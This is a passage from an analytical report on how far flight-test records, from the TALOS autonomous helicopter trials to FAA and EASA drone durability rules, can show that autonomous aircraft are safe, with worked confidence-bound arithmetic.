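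Some causes of failure can also affect the whole fleet at once. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developers assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals at all. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A hundred aircraft carrying such software could build up a long failure-free record while the signals were available, then all fail in the same minute when the signals were lost. Aircraft flying in the same area also share weather, so a hundred drones over one town on a calm afternoon log 100 flight hours every hour but experience only one hour of the town's weather.

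### Targets per flight hour and per fleet

A target per flight hour limits the risk of a single hour's flying, but the number of accidents also depends on how much the fleet flies. At one crash per million hours, and with each aircraft flying 1,000 hours a year, a fleet of 100 would have one crash every ten years on average. A fleet of 10,000 would have ten a year. The risk to a passenger on any one flight is the same, but people who live under a busy delivery route may reasonably care more about the total.

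NASA asked participants at its workshop whether a company with 100 times as many aircraft should have to meet a safety target 100 times as strict. The slides don't answer the question. They note that the public accepts other kinds of transport that are less safe than aviation, and they warn that too strict a target could keep air taxis from entering service.

Littlewood and Strigini used a fleet calculation to defend the one-in-a-billion figure, which can look absurdly strict for a single aircraft. For a fleet of 1,000 airliners over 30 years, they put the chance of at least one catastrophic failure of a given critical system at about 10%. If each airliner has 100 catastrophic failure conditions, as regulators assumed, and each only just meets its target, the same fleet would have about ten catastrophes on average over its lifetime.

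When a safety target applies to a whole fleet, the evidence needed grows with the fleet. Suppose a regulator allows fewer than one crash a year across all of a company's aircraft. The permitted rate per hour is then one divided by the fleet's yearly hours, so the 3/r rule requires three crash-free years of flying by the whole fleet, whatever its size. If a company met this with 100 aircraft and then expanded to 10,000 with the same usage per aircraft, its crash-free record would still be compatible with nearly 100 crashes a year.

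## When a test flight counts as evidence about real missions

A clean flight record is evidence about future flights only if those flights resemble the past ones. In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, Costello, Jewell and Xu (2020) compared two sets of helicopter flights that used essentially the same landing software. The first set followed a test team's script, and the second was flown for Marines on exercise. The pilot on board never aborted a landing for safety reasons in either set, but Costello and colleagues concluded that the software would have passed on the first set and failed on the second.

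### A helicopter that chose where to land

The aircraft was a UH-1, a military utility helicopter. The American company Aurora Flight Sciences fitted it with a decision engine called TALOS under a contract from the US Office of Naval Research. In the resupply programme, called AACUS, a Marine asks for supplies, and the helicopter flies to the Marine's position, picks a landing site nearby, lands, and waits while the Marine unloads. TALOS maps the ground in three dimensions with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The FAA allowed the flights on an experimental certificate, on condition that a qualified helicopter commander was always aboard. The same test pilot served as commander throughout, monitoring the software's choices and taking over if necessary.

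TALOS was a technology demonstration, and nobody applied to clear it for service. Costello and colleagues re-analysed the data to see how it would have fared in the US Navy's approval process. They used 21 flights from December 2017 to May 2018, by which time changes to the software no longer affected how it chose sites. They treated six flights as a developmental test and fifteen as an operational test, and set the pass mark for the developmental test themselves. Jewell was a test pilot at Aurora, so the study was not fully independent, but its conclusion was unfavourable to Aurora's system.

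Their standard was SWEEP, a checklist that Navy and Marine Corps helicopter crews use before they land on unprepared ground:

- Size and slope. The contract required a clear circle 10 metres in radius, with a further 10 metres between its edge and any obstacle. The UH-1's rotor reaches only about 7.4 metres from its hub. The slope had to be under 3 degrees, half of what the helicopter can handle.
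- Wind. TALOS estimated the wind by comparing the control inputs with the helicopter's track over the ground. It stopped updating the estimate 50 feet above the ground, and turned the nose into the wind before landing.
- Elevation. The air is thinner at high sites, which reduces the power available.
- Escape route. TALOS had to plan a way out before each approach and fly it if the site became unsafe.
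- Power. The helicopter needs some to spare. Every test site left a margin of more than 5%.

The study did not evaluate elevation or power, so the flights tested only part of what a pilot checks. The contract also required TALOS to detect an object the size of an 18-inch equipment case, because a helicopter that lands with one skid on an obstacle can roll over.

### Scripted landings in Virginia

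The six developmental flights took place at Quantico, a Marine Corps base in Virginia. The test team laid out equipment cases and other obstacles so that TALOS had to find the clear ground between them. On five of the flights, somebody drove a golf cart into the landing site during an approach, and the helicopter broke off and flew its escape route. To pass, TALOS had to make at least 25 autonomous landings without the pilot aborting any approach because the software had violated a requirement. It made 33 landings with no such aborts.

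The pilot still took over several times for other reasons. On the first flight, TALOS chose one spot too close to a road and another too close to people. Both spots met every written requirement, but the pilot disengaged the software and picked a better place. TALOS stopped searching as soon as it found a valid site. On the second flight, the pilot took over to land nearer to senior officers who were waiting to see the helicopter.

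The flying also had faults. The helicopter once strayed outside its planned escape route because the plan did not match its manoeuvrability. Its landings were less consistent in gusty wind, and changes in the cargo load sometimes kept the skids from touching down together. Costello and colleagues recommended fixes, but considered none of these faults serious enough to hold back the operational test.

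### Landings for Marines in California

The demonstrations impressed senior Marine officers, who asked whether the helicopter could resupply Marines in the field. In April and May 2018 it flew 15 times at Twentynine Palms, a desert training base in California. Five flights were for preparation, and ten directly supported a large exercise. Costello and colleagues now judged TALOS by whether the pilot agreed with its choices.

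On the first flight, TALOS found a valid landing spot in only two of the four zones it examined because of vegetation. The sites at Quantico had been free of brush, but the desert had plants ranging from tumbleweed to shoulder-high bushes. The pilot thought the helicopter could have landed where TALOS rejected the ground, although it would have taken judgement and close coordination with the crew. TALOS classified anything about 11 inches high as a large obstacle and ruled out an area around it. An experienced pilot would have ignored many of the small shrubs and tumbleweeds, knowing that the rotor's downwash would blow them away.

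On 14 May, Marines at a dirt runway marked the landing spot with sandbags, which is standard practice. TALOS classified the sandbags as an obstruction and chose another spot. The helicopter had to refuel at the marked spot, so the pilot took control and landed there. On a later flight, Marines needed water at a site with so much foliage that TALOS had difficulty finding anywhere to land, and the pilot again landed manually.

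Dust caused less trouble than the engineers had feared. They had worried that the lidar would not penetrate it and that TALOS would break off good approaches. A helicopter landing in a desert can raise so much dust that the crew lose sight of the ground, a condition called brownout. On one flight, TALOS completed the landing in what the pilot considered a full brownout.

Costello and colleagues report 46 autonomous landings in the desert, although their flight-by-flight figures add up to 47. They also number the water delivery as flight 125, but their list of flights has no flight 125. The entry for flight 124 records a disagreement about obstacles and the size of the site, so it may be the water delivery.

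After seeing the study's results, senior naval officers who decide when helicopter pilots are fully qualified agreed unanimously that TALOS could not be trusted with decisions reserved for fully qualified pilots. The study's committee of flight-test experts concluded that TALOS was unsuitable for the landing mission and that the Navy's airworthiness authority would not have cleared it.

### What zero aborts can show

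At 95% confidence, the 33 landings at Quantico rule out only safety-abort rates above about 8.7% per landing. The 46 in the desert rule out rates above 6.3%, or 6.2% if there were 47. The pass mark of 25 landings would have ruled out only rates above 11.3%. The Quantico record is consistent with a safety abort on roughly one landing in twelve, and no squadron would send out a new pilot alone if an instructor might still have to step in that often.

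The zero also depends on which takeovers count. Costello and colleagues counted an abort in the desert only if the pilot acted for reasons of flight safety, so the sandbags and the water delivery left the total at zero. Other definitions give quite different results:

| What counts as a failure in the desert | Failures | Attempts | Rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aborts for safety | 0 | 46 | above 6.3% |
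| Takeovers for the sandbags and the water | 2 | 48 | above 12.5% |
| Those takeovers, plus the two zones refused on the first flight | 4 | 50 | above 17.4% |

The table assumes that the 46 landings exclude the takeovers and refusals. The two larger failure counts are minimums, because the study gives examples of takeovers but no total. Landings on the same flight also have the same weather and often similar ground, so the 46 landings probably provide less information than 46 independent trials would.

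These definitions are all valid. A safety engineer may want the first, and a Marine waiting for water may want the third. But a team that chooses its definition after the flights can pick the one that gives the best result, so the test plan should specify the definition, the number of landings and the rule for stopping.

### Safe decisions and useful ones

Costello and colleagues found that none of the TALOS software's decisions would have led to an unsafe condition. TALOS failed because it was not useful enough. In the extreme case, a helicopter that rejected every landing site would avoid landing accidents but deliver nothing.

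TALOS was designed to be cautious. A circle with a radius of 20 metres covers about 1,260 square metres, more than seven times the area swept by the rotor. A circle that large rules out few landing sites in open country, but in desert scrub it rules out places where an ordinary crew would land.

The safety case for an aircraft with nobody aboard should cover refusals to land, because the aircraft still has to come down somewhere. A helicopter that can't land beside its fuel may later have to choose among worse sites. People on the ground may also be in danger if essential supplies don't arrive.

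If a system rejects too many landing sites, its owners also come under pressure to loosen the limits. Suppose Aurora had cut the required clearance from 20 metres to 12. TALOS would have accepted sites that it had rejected before, and none of the 46 landings would have been at those sites. The record supports a claim about landings with at least 20 metres of clearance, but it gives little support for a claim about landings with less, even if the rest of the software stays the same.

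The standard for suitability can also be criticised because it rewards agreement with a pilot. Software may sometimes have good reasons to choose differently, for example because lidar may work in dust that a crew can't see through. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the judgement the officers wanted is hard to measure. They compare the problem with aircraft handling in the 1920s and 1930s, when designers doubted that objective standards could capture what pilots needed. Engineers eventually produced the Cooper–Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how an aircraft handles. Costello took this scale as a model in his dissertation and used simulations to look for a similar measure of when degraded sensors no longer give an autonomous aircraft an adequate picture of its surroundings.

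### What makes a flight representative

A test is representative if the conditions that affect failure occur in it about as often as they will in service. The AACUS flights were more representative in some respects than in others.

The desert flights exposed the problem with brush, but no site in either test required a complicated escape route or left the helicopter short of power. The flights therefore give little support for landings in a narrow mountain valley. The strongest reported wind at Quantico was 14 knots, with gusts to 19. All the flights took place between December and May, so they missed the height of summer, when hot air reduces a helicopter's lift.

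The task also matters. Costello and colleagues assessed only the landing, which is one part of a resupply mission, but on the sandbag flight the need to refuel made an otherwise acceptable landing spot useless.

The people on the ground were real Marines with their own habits, and a test team would probably not have thought to use their sandbags as an obstacle test. But an experimental test pilot flew every AACUS mission, whereas operational tests are supposed to use ordinary crews.

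Rare events are different, because representative flying produces few of them. Flights with a scripted golf cart tested the escape manoeuvre five times out of six, while the desert results record such manoeuvres on only three flights out of fifteen. A team that wants evidence about how the aircraft responds to a vehicle entering the landing site will learn more from a day of scripted golf cart tests than from months of ordinary deliveries. It still needs the ordinary deliveries to learn how often vehicles enter the site and what else happens that nobody thought to script.

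The desert flights were not all equally representative of real missions. During the preparation flights, the team chose several sites to test how TALOS performed in dust. Only 31 of the 47 listed landings came on the ten flights that supported the exercise. With no safety aborts, those 31 landings rule out a safety-abort rate above about 9.2% per landing.

More test landings don't make up for a condition missing from the test. If a share u of real missions involves conditions that never occurred in the test, the test record alone cannot rule out an overall failure rate of u. Suppose one delivery in twenty goes to a site marked with sandbags, and the test includes no such site. A thousand perfect test landings would still be compatible with failure on 5% of deliveries. To claim a lower rate, the team needs test flights with sandbags or an argument from the design that sandbags make no difference.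 Such an argument can be wrong even when made in good faith, as it would have been if the AACUS team had made it at Quantico.

### What would have happened without the pilot

When a safety pilot takes over and lands the aircraft, the flight record doesn't show what the software would have done next, which is what matters for a future aircraft without a pilot.

For some of the AACUS takeovers, one can reasonably guess what would have happened without the takeover. On the sandbag flight, TALOS had already chosen another spot and would probably have landed there safely, away from the fuel. On the water flight, it would probably have returned to its holding point with the water still aboard. Landing near the senior officers' display would have been inconvenient at worst. The outcome of landing near people on the ground is harder to assess, because it would have depended on where they walked as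 the helicopter came down.

If nobody can reconstruct how the approaches would have ended without a takeover, the result should be given as a range. Suppose a programme has 1,000 approaches, ten takeovers and no other failures. If all ten would have ended well, the record rules out failure rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence. If all ten would have ended badly, it rules out only rates above about 1.7%, a limit nearly six times higher. Flying another thousand approaches of the same kind would not show how those ten would have ended.

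Engineers can narrow the range by replaying the recorded sensor data in a simulator with the pilot's inputs removed. This works better for a fixed obstacle than for a person or another aircraft, whose movements might have changed in response to the helicopter. The team can also record the pilot's reason straight after each takeover, before anyone knows the results. In some tests, the pilot can agree to wait to take over until the aircraft reaches a preset limit. This gives more information about the software but leaves less time to correct a mistake.

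Takeover counts from different programmes are hard to compare, because a cautious pilot takes over earlier than a relaxed one. A count of zero doesn't prove that the software made good decisions, because the pilot may have missed an error that happened to do no harm, or someone on the ground may have corrected it.

### Autonomous flights in 2025 and 2026

The possibility of correction from the ground matters for the best-known recent flight. In September 2026, an autonomous Cessna Caravan, a single-engine cargo aircraft, crossed the United States from California to North Carolina. Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026) gives the distance as 3,199 miles, with no control inputs from the safety pilot on board. Taxiing, take-offs and landings were automatic, and the aircraft rerouted around thunderstorms. *Joby Autonomous Caravan Flies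 Cross-Country Without Pilot Input* (Daleo, 2026) makes clear that the journey had several legs. The claim that it was the first of its kind comes from Joby itself.

A remote pilot on the ground could also intervene. Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) describes this pilot as legally in command, supervising the flight, updating the flight plan and dealing with air traffic control. A detour around a thunderstorm may therefore reflect the remote pilot's judgement as much as the software's. The absence of cockpit inputs supports the claim that the aircraft can fly such a journey under remote supervision, but not that it could do so unsupervised.

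The crossing also provides very little evidence about failure rates. Joby Aviation's list of stops implies at least four landings, and four landings without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 53% per landing. Joby counts more than 400 flights and 800 automated hours for the aircraft. Even if all those hours had been flown without a failure on unchanged software, they would rule out only rates above one failure in about 267 hours. The crossing is better evidence about variety, since it took the aircraft to a busy airport in Phoenix and to places where the system had not been used before.

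Joby's military flights come closer to an operational test. Weitering (2025), in *Joby Demonstrates Autonomous Flight in Pacific Defense Exercise*, reports 43.7 flight hours over Hawaii and the Pacific during a month-long US Air Force exercise in July and August 2025. Only 14 of those hours, in six sorties, took place within the exercise itself, according to I-Connect007's *Joby Completes Landmark U.S. Defense Exercise with Autonomous Flight Technology*. A ground station in Guam controlled the aircraft from thousands of miles away. Every flight carried a safety pilot, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise*.

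The flights included cargo deliveries and in-flight changes of task. They support a claim that the aircraft can do useful military work under human supervision. AFRL's *Autonomous aviation transforms logistics during AGILE FLAG 24-3 exercise* describes an earlier exercise in which two Air Force wings used aircraft from Joby and Reliable Robotics to carry parts and supplies. Joby reports that its deliveries returned some aircraft to flight about a day sooner than usual. This is good evidence of suitability, but flight hours and delivery times don't show how often a pilot had to step in, or why.

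Software has performed a much more demanding task on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. In 2024, the US defence research agency DARPA announced that software trained by machine learning had flown the jet in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were aboard and did not have to switch the software off during the dogfights. The flights support a claim about close manoeuvring under training rules, but they are weak evidence for a failure rate, partly because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights.

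Reliable Robotics staged dangerous moments on purpose instead of flying a long journey. AIN's *Reliable Completes FAA Detect-and-avoid Flight Tests Near Airports* describes flights for the FAA at Hollister, a small airport in California, where the company's Caravan met other aircraft in and around the traffic pattern. The "intruder" was a Cessna 182, according to FLYING Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Help FAA Test ACAS X*. The flights tested ACAS X, the FAA's new family of collision-avoidance software. The software behaved differently near the airport than in cruise, consistent with how pilots on instrument flight plans adjust to visual traffic.

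Close encounters are rare in ordinary flying, so staging them gives far more evidence per hour. That evidence mostly helps to develop the standard that such systems will have to meet, and Reliable sent its results to the committees writing it. The FAA's *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report Reliable Robotics* explains that nobody had validated one proposed arrangement, in which ground sensors send the positions of other aircraft to an onboard processor. The tests do not show that the aircraft can avoid traffic by itself, because the system gives its warnings and advice to a remote pilot. The intruder's crew also knew the plan, so their flying was more predictable than that of a student pilot who turns the wrong way near an airport.

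Some test flights are evidence about a simulator's accuracy. By 2024, Reliable had run five million hours of simulation but expected to fly only hundreds of hours, its chief executive told Aerospace Testing International. It could not fly every combination of wind, loading and equipment failure, so it used flights to check that the simulated aircraft behaved like the real one. If the two match, hundreds of flight hours can support conclusions from millions of simulated ones, but only for conditions that the simulator represents correctly. Reliable had also made a 12-minute flight with nobody aboard. The flight was short, but it tested the aircraft without a pilot in the cockpit who could take over.

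More representative records may come from a three-year US government programme that lets companies fly new aircraft before certification. *DOT's 26-State Electric and Autonomous Aircraft Trials Officially Begin* (Daleo, 2026) reports that it started in July 2026 with medical deliveries in Maryland and Virginia. Reliable's Caravan joined in October at Albuquerque, a large airport it shares with civil and military traffic. *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026) describes plans to expand to other airports in the region. The programme may also allow commercial cargo flights before certification. Demonstrations at Albuquerque support a claim about operating among other traffic at that airport. Regular cargo service would add evidence about night flights, delays and tired ground crews, which demonstrations usually avoid.

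Merlin, another developer of autonomous flight systems, passed a regulatory review in August 2026 that did not depend on flight evidence. *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that New Zealand's aviation regulator finished reviewing the computer that directs the flight path and a system that interprets spoken instructions from air traffic control. The regulator examined whether Merlin had tested and verified the software against its requirements. The review is not final certification, but it provides design-stage evidence that the components do what their specifications require. Merlin and the regulator have also agreed on what evidence the speech system's machine learning will need. Recordings from ordinary flights would help to show whether the system can understand a hurried controller on a noisy frequency in real conditions.

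## Approval rules based on flight hours

Regulators approve most aircraft mainly on design-stage evidence and use test flights to check it. For some small drones, they instead accept a long run of flights without a serious failure in place of most of the analysis. This is practical because they accept far higher failure rates for these drones than for airliners. If a drone is allowed to lose control once in 1,000 hours, the 3/r rule calls for about 3,000 failure-free hours, which a few aircraft can fly in several months.

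The FAA calls its version durability and reliability testing. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for the MK27-2, an Amazon delivery drone, set out what a company has to show. The MK27-2 weighs up to 89 pounds, is about six and a half feet wide, and takes off vertically. It cruises at up to 60 knots, no higher than 400 feet. Amazon wanted one pilot to supervise up to 20 of the drones as they flew beyond the pilot's sight and over people. Amazon applied in 2017 for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design, and the FAA finalized the criteria more than four years later.

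### What the drone has to do

Amazon first had to write a concept of operations describing the intended work, the weather, the crew's duties, the radio links, the airspace and the ground below. This description determines the operating limits and the amount of testing. A drone that does farm work in the countryside needs fewer test hours than the same drone delivering packages in a city. The FAA had planned to tie the testing to population density but changed its mind, because density is based on where people live. A city route may follow a greenway with few people on it, while an industrial district with few residents may be crowded during working hours.

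The flights must reach the limits of the operating domain, including the worst combinations of weight, balance, wind, temperature and number of drones per pilot. They must also include a mix of routes that represents the planned service. The programme therefore combines developmental and operational testing.

Several conditions stop a company from making its drone look better in the tests than it is. The pilots must have average skill, the ground equipment may be no better than the minimum specification, and mechanics may do no more maintenance than the manual prescribes. Once a drone has started the tests, the company must report every flight the drone makes.

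The drone fails if any malfunction leads to a loss of flight, a loss of control, a loss of containment or an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. Loss of flight means that the drone can't complete the flight as planned, including the landing. Loss of containment means that it strays from the permitted area or path. This definition is much stricter than counting accidents, because a drone that parachutes gently into an empty field outside the recovery area has still failed. Under such a definition, the AACUS helicopter might well have failed when it would not land beside the Marines' sandbags, although nobody was in danger.

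Engineers must also cause failures on purpose, at the worst moment of the flight and with the maximum number of drones per pilot. They disable motors, the radio link, satellite navigation and the control station, and the drone passes if it stays under control and inside its area. The FAA exempts parts that can't fail safely, such as a wing spar, and requires inspections or replacement dates for them instead. It doesn't require tests of emergency equipment that isn't needed for normal flight. A safety case that relies on a parachute to protect people below therefore needs separate evidence that the parachute opens.

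ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) turns these requirements into a list of flights. It calls for at least three drones with the same fixed hardware and software. They make at least three flights at 105% of maximum take-off weight, three at the extremes of temperature and, if the company wants approval for night flying, three at night. If one pilot controls several drones, the testers trigger failures in three of them at once, and at least one failure must need the pilot's attention. Three successful night flights show that the drone can fly at night, but at 95% confidence they rule out only failure rates above 63% per flight.

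ASTM limits the practice to low-risk drones, which must stay below 400 feet, avoid open-air crowds and known icing, and have no more than 25,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy. An MK27-2 at its top cruising speed has about 14,200 foot-pounds of kinetic energy, so the low-risk category includes aircraft that could easily kill someone.

### Where the hours come from

The ASTM practice sets no total number of hours and no confidence level, and the FAA gives its detailed test requirements only to applicants. European regulators have been more open about their calculations. They use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. A company uses it to rate the danger a planned operation poses to people on the ground and to other aircraft. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sorts operations into six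 levels, called SAILs, with stricter safety objectives at higher levels. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA (2025), explains that each level corresponds to a maximum rate at which the operator may lose control of the operation.

EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) gives that rate as 10 to the power of minus the SAIL, per flight hour. At SAIL 3, this is one loss of control in 1,000 hours. EASA then applies the 3/r rule at 95% confidence and gets 3,000 hours. The UK CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methodology*, guidance from Britain's civil regulator, extends the series:

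| SAIL | Highest accepted rate of losing control | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One in 10 hours | 30 |
| 2 | One in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | One in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | One in 10,000 | 30,000 |

SAIL 5 would take 300,000 flight hours by the same arithmetic. The UK CAA gives no figure for SAIL 5 and considers the method unfeasible above that level.

Manufacturers and national regulators objected to the 3,000-hour requirement in comments on the draft of EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS*. The drone maker XSun asked why 1,000 hours would not be enough to show that a drone meets a limit of one failure in 1,000 hours. A drone that only just meets that limit has a 37% chance of flying 1,000 hours without a failure, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence. Spain's regulator calculated that 3,000 hours would take more than a year at eight hours a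 day and proposed 300 hours. But 300 hours supports only the SAIL 2 limit, and three drones each flying eight hours a day would finish 3,000 hours in 125 days.

EASA allowed companies to replace flight hours with laboratory hours if they could show that these give the same confidence. Companies could also reduce the flying by accepting tighter limits on where the drone flies, or by counting suitable flights from lower-risk operations. EASA considered 95% confidence largely sufficient given the other uncertainties. That seems right, because raising it to 99% would add 1,600 hours but provide no evidence about conditions in which the drone never flew.

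EASA told one commenter, a Finnish consultancy, that the FAA's hours also come from the 3/r rule, but that the FAA's required failure rates are not public. The consultancy mentioned American discussions of 7,000 hours for operations at SAIL 4. If that figure is right, it is well below the European one. A drone that just met the SAIL 4 limit would have about an even chance of flying 7,000 hours without losing control, so the confidence would be about 50% instead of 95%.

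### Earning hours in service

The British guidance also lets operators use hours from real deliveries to gain approval for riskier flying. In the UK CAA's example, an operator starts at SAIL 2 over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without losing control, it may move up to SAIL 3 and fly over areas with up to 5,000. The permitted failure rate falls tenfold as the number of people below rises tenfold, so the expected harm stays about the same.

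This uses in-service flight evidence directly, and has the advantage that ordinary crews produce the evidence while doing real work. Its weakness is that a place with ten times as many people may also have taller buildings, more radio interference and fewer empty places for an emergency landing. The UK CAA therefore requires the operator to show that the denser area brings no new hazards, or to address any that it does bring by test or analysis. Operators may pool their hours if their drones, procedures and training are equivalent.

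At SAIL 3, the standard route is now for designers to declare that they meet a set of design objectives, under EASA's *Means of compliance (MoC) for the design of UAS*. Companies that would rather rely on functional tests have to ask their competent authority for guidance.

### Which drones passed

Matternet's M2, a delivery quadcopter, is the best-known success in the United States. Aviation Week's *Matternet Announces Progress Toward Drone Type Certificate* describes the durability and reliability tests as one of the last steps in the M2's approval. In September 2022, Matternet (2022) announced that the M2 was the first non-military drone to receive an FAA type certificate, after a four-year evaluation. AVweb's *First Drone Earns FAA Type Certificate* reports that the M2 was already flying commercially under an exemption during the evaluation. Outsiders can't tell what failure rate the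 tests ruled out, although Matternet's announcement describes the evaluation as proof of safety and reliability.

In March 2022 the FAA issued criteria for the Wingcopter 198 US similar to those for Amazon's drone (FAA, 2022), and it did the same for the Flirtey F4.5 (FAA, 2022). Both companies still had to pass the tests before their drones could be certified.

University researchers followed several early applicants for 23 months in an FAA-funded study, ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022). The original estimate for the whole process was 90 days. After two and a half years, some companies had dropped out, and the researchers knew of only a few that had reached the flight tests, which were supposed to make approval simpler. Reviews of a single document could take three months or more, and the FAA changed its templates and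 reassigned project managers. It also began basing the test hours on a "reliability category" instead of population density, and this change made it hard for companies to plan their tests and budgets.

### The argument over software

The FAA received 27 sets of comments on its proposal for the Amazon drone. The sharpest disagreement was over whether flight tests can replace an examination of how the company writes its software. EASA suggested adding either system requirements or a structured development process for critical software. Two individuals wanted DO-178C, the standard for software in crewed aircraft. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, asked for some software engineering principles and for the system safety analysis that airliners undergo, in which engineers work out how each failure could arise and how likely it is.

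The FAA declined all of this, replying that it meant to evaluate the aircraft as a whole and that looking directly at the development process would be more detailed than it intended. Amazon had to test any software that could affect safety, track every version and record defects. Amazon could choose to use DO-178C. The FAA considered the usual safety analysis inappropriate for such a small and simple aircraft, and relied on "system reliability through testing" instead.

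There is a good case for basing approval on flight hours. For a small drone, 3,000 hours of suitable flying can support the failure rate required, which compliance with DO-178C cannot do. Flying also exposes mismatches between the software, motors, sensors and radio that a review of the software alone could miss. Flight testing works even for a neural network whose design nobody can fully explain. Many small companies also buy parts from suppliers who won't share the details. ASSURE found that several applicants could not get the detailed drawings of such parts that the FAA requested. A rule that demanded full development records might exclude a reliable drone because of missing paperwork.

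The argument for EASA and the pilots' position begins with the fact that an average failure rate doesn't show how many drones could fail together. A software fault shared by the whole fleet, like the hidden dependence on satellite signals, could make one pilot lose 20 drones at once. The FAA's staged failures help, since they include the loss of satellite navigation, but engineers can stage only the failures they have thought of. They would find the others through a systematic safety analysis. EASA pointed out that the FAA's criteria seemed to need such an analysis, because a company can't test its probable failures without first identifying them. The FAA conceded that some analysis might be necessary for this purpose.

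That concession weakens the claim that testing the whole aircraft is enough. Flight hours can support a claim about the average failure rate in the conditions flown, which may be sufficient for a light drone over open country. With 20 drones per pilot over a city, the chance of simultaneous failures also matters, and flight hours provide little evidence of it.

EASA's method accepts flight hours as evidence for many requirements but asks for other evidence about how the company developed its systems. The UK CAA warns that operating time may not allow an accurate assessment of software and complex electronics, and calls for specific analyses suited to the level of risk. When Azur Drones objected that flying can't show that no single failure causes a loss of control, EASA replied that enough well-chosen hours could reasonably support that conclusion, or at least show that such a failure was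 sufficiently unlikely. The second claim is much easier to defend. A fault that occurs on average once in 10,000 hours has a 74% chance of not appearing in 3,000 hours, but a fleet flying 100,000 hours a year would encounter it about ten times a year.

### Whether a failure restarts the count

The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, asked the FAA not to make a company automatically restart its count of flight hours after a failure if the company found the cause and showed that its remedy worked. The FAA did not adopt the request. It answered that no percentage of failures was acceptable, that companies had to show reliability through successful flight hours, and that it did not intend to require analysis as part of this. It left the details to an agreement with each applicant.

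The coalition's argument was reasonable, because a strict test rejects many good drones. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 hours, a drone that fails on average once in 3,000 hours is three times better than it needs to be, yet it has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 hours without a failure. If a loose connector brings it down after 2,900 hours, discarding the whole record seems wasteful.

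The difficulty is that the company may have misdiagnosed the failure, or introduced a new fault while removing the old one. Suppose a drone fails after 2,000 hours, the company changes it, and it then flies another 1,000 hours without trouble. What the record shows depends on the repair:

- If the repair removed the fault completely and did no other harm, the drone has in effect flown 3,000 failure-free hours. This rules out rates above one failure in 1,000 hours at 95% confidence.
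- If the repair made no difference, the record is one failure in 3,000 hours, which rules out only rates above one in about 630.
- If the repair changed the drone so much that the earlier hours no longer apply, the remaining 1,000 hours rule out only rates above one in about 330.

The flight record can't show which of these is true, so the company has to argue for the first by analyzing the failure and testing the repair. The FAA wanted to avoid needing that kind of evidence.

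If applicants could restart the test without limit, even a poor drone would eventually pass. The FAA partly guards against this by requiring the report to include every flight by a test drone, so a reviewer can see how many attempts came before the successful one.

EASA chose something close to what the coalition wanted. After a failure that breaks the pass criteria, the company investigates the cause and agrees any changes with EASA. If a change might undermine the earlier hours, the company runs more tests to show that those hours still count, then resumes where it left off. It repeats everything only in extreme cases, normally when the change comes early in the test and there is little to repeat. In comments to EASA, one of the FAA's research offices doubted that a drone that kept changing during the test could provide a valid sample, and EASA clarified the text in response. The doubt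 is justified if anyone presents the final total as 3,000 hours on one design. The European approach is still reasonable as long as the safety case states that the total depends on the investigation as well as the flying.

### The 150-hour rule for other aircraft

The general US rule depends much less on flight hours. Under 14 CFR 21.35, companies seeking a type certificate for most kinds of aircraft must fly at least 150 hours to check that the aircraft works properly and reliably. The minimum is 300 hours if the aircraft has turbine engines of a type not previously used in a certified aircraft. Europe has a rule with the same figures, and EASA's *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for VTOL-capable aircraft* (2024) explains it for air taxis.

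A company that tested drones complained to EASA that a small drone at SAIL 2 might need 300 flight hours when the rule for larger aircraft required only 150. The hours serve different purposes. Even without a failure, 150 hours would rule out only failure rates above one in 50 hours, which is too weak to be the main evidence for an aircraft with passengers. EASA describes the air taxi flights as a check that the design is mature enough for regular operation, and companies have to address critical failures separately. The main safety argument rests on the safety analysis and the other tests that the FAA waived for Amazon.

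The 150 hours are nevertheless closer to real service than much other test flying. EASA wants one main aircraft to follow a continuous schedule, as though it were in service, with the operator's own pilots and mechanics where possible. These flights are normally the last step before the aircraft enters service, and they may lead to changes in the design or the manuals. Companies may also count some hours from earlier development flights on other aircraft, but they typically propose reducing those hours by 20% to 50% because the aircraft and the flying were different. To get credit for 40 hours, a company would have to fly between 50 and 80. Regulators have no exact formula for reducing the credit given to less representative hours.

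### What Part 108 would change

The proposed Part 108 rule would replace the type certificate with a manufacturer's declaration that its design meets industry standards accepted by the FAA. The company would have to test the design, including in flight. This could avoid many of the delays that the ASSURE researchers recorded, because the FAA would no longer negotiate separate criteria for each model. The FAA would also rely more on the company's judgement of its own tests, so the standards would need to be clear about which failures count, what happens after a repair and which flights the company must report.

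The rule was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, so companies that want to fly beyond the operator's sight must keep using type certificates, waivers and exemptions.

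## Combining design evidence and flight hours in one estimate

A thousand failure-free flights rule out only failure rates above about three in 1,000, however carefully the developers wrote the software. Most engineers would still trust a short, formally proved program more than a large neural network with the same record. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities with new data, can account for this difference. An engineer starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the flights. She then gets the posterior by giving less weight to the rates that would have made a failure-free record unlikely.

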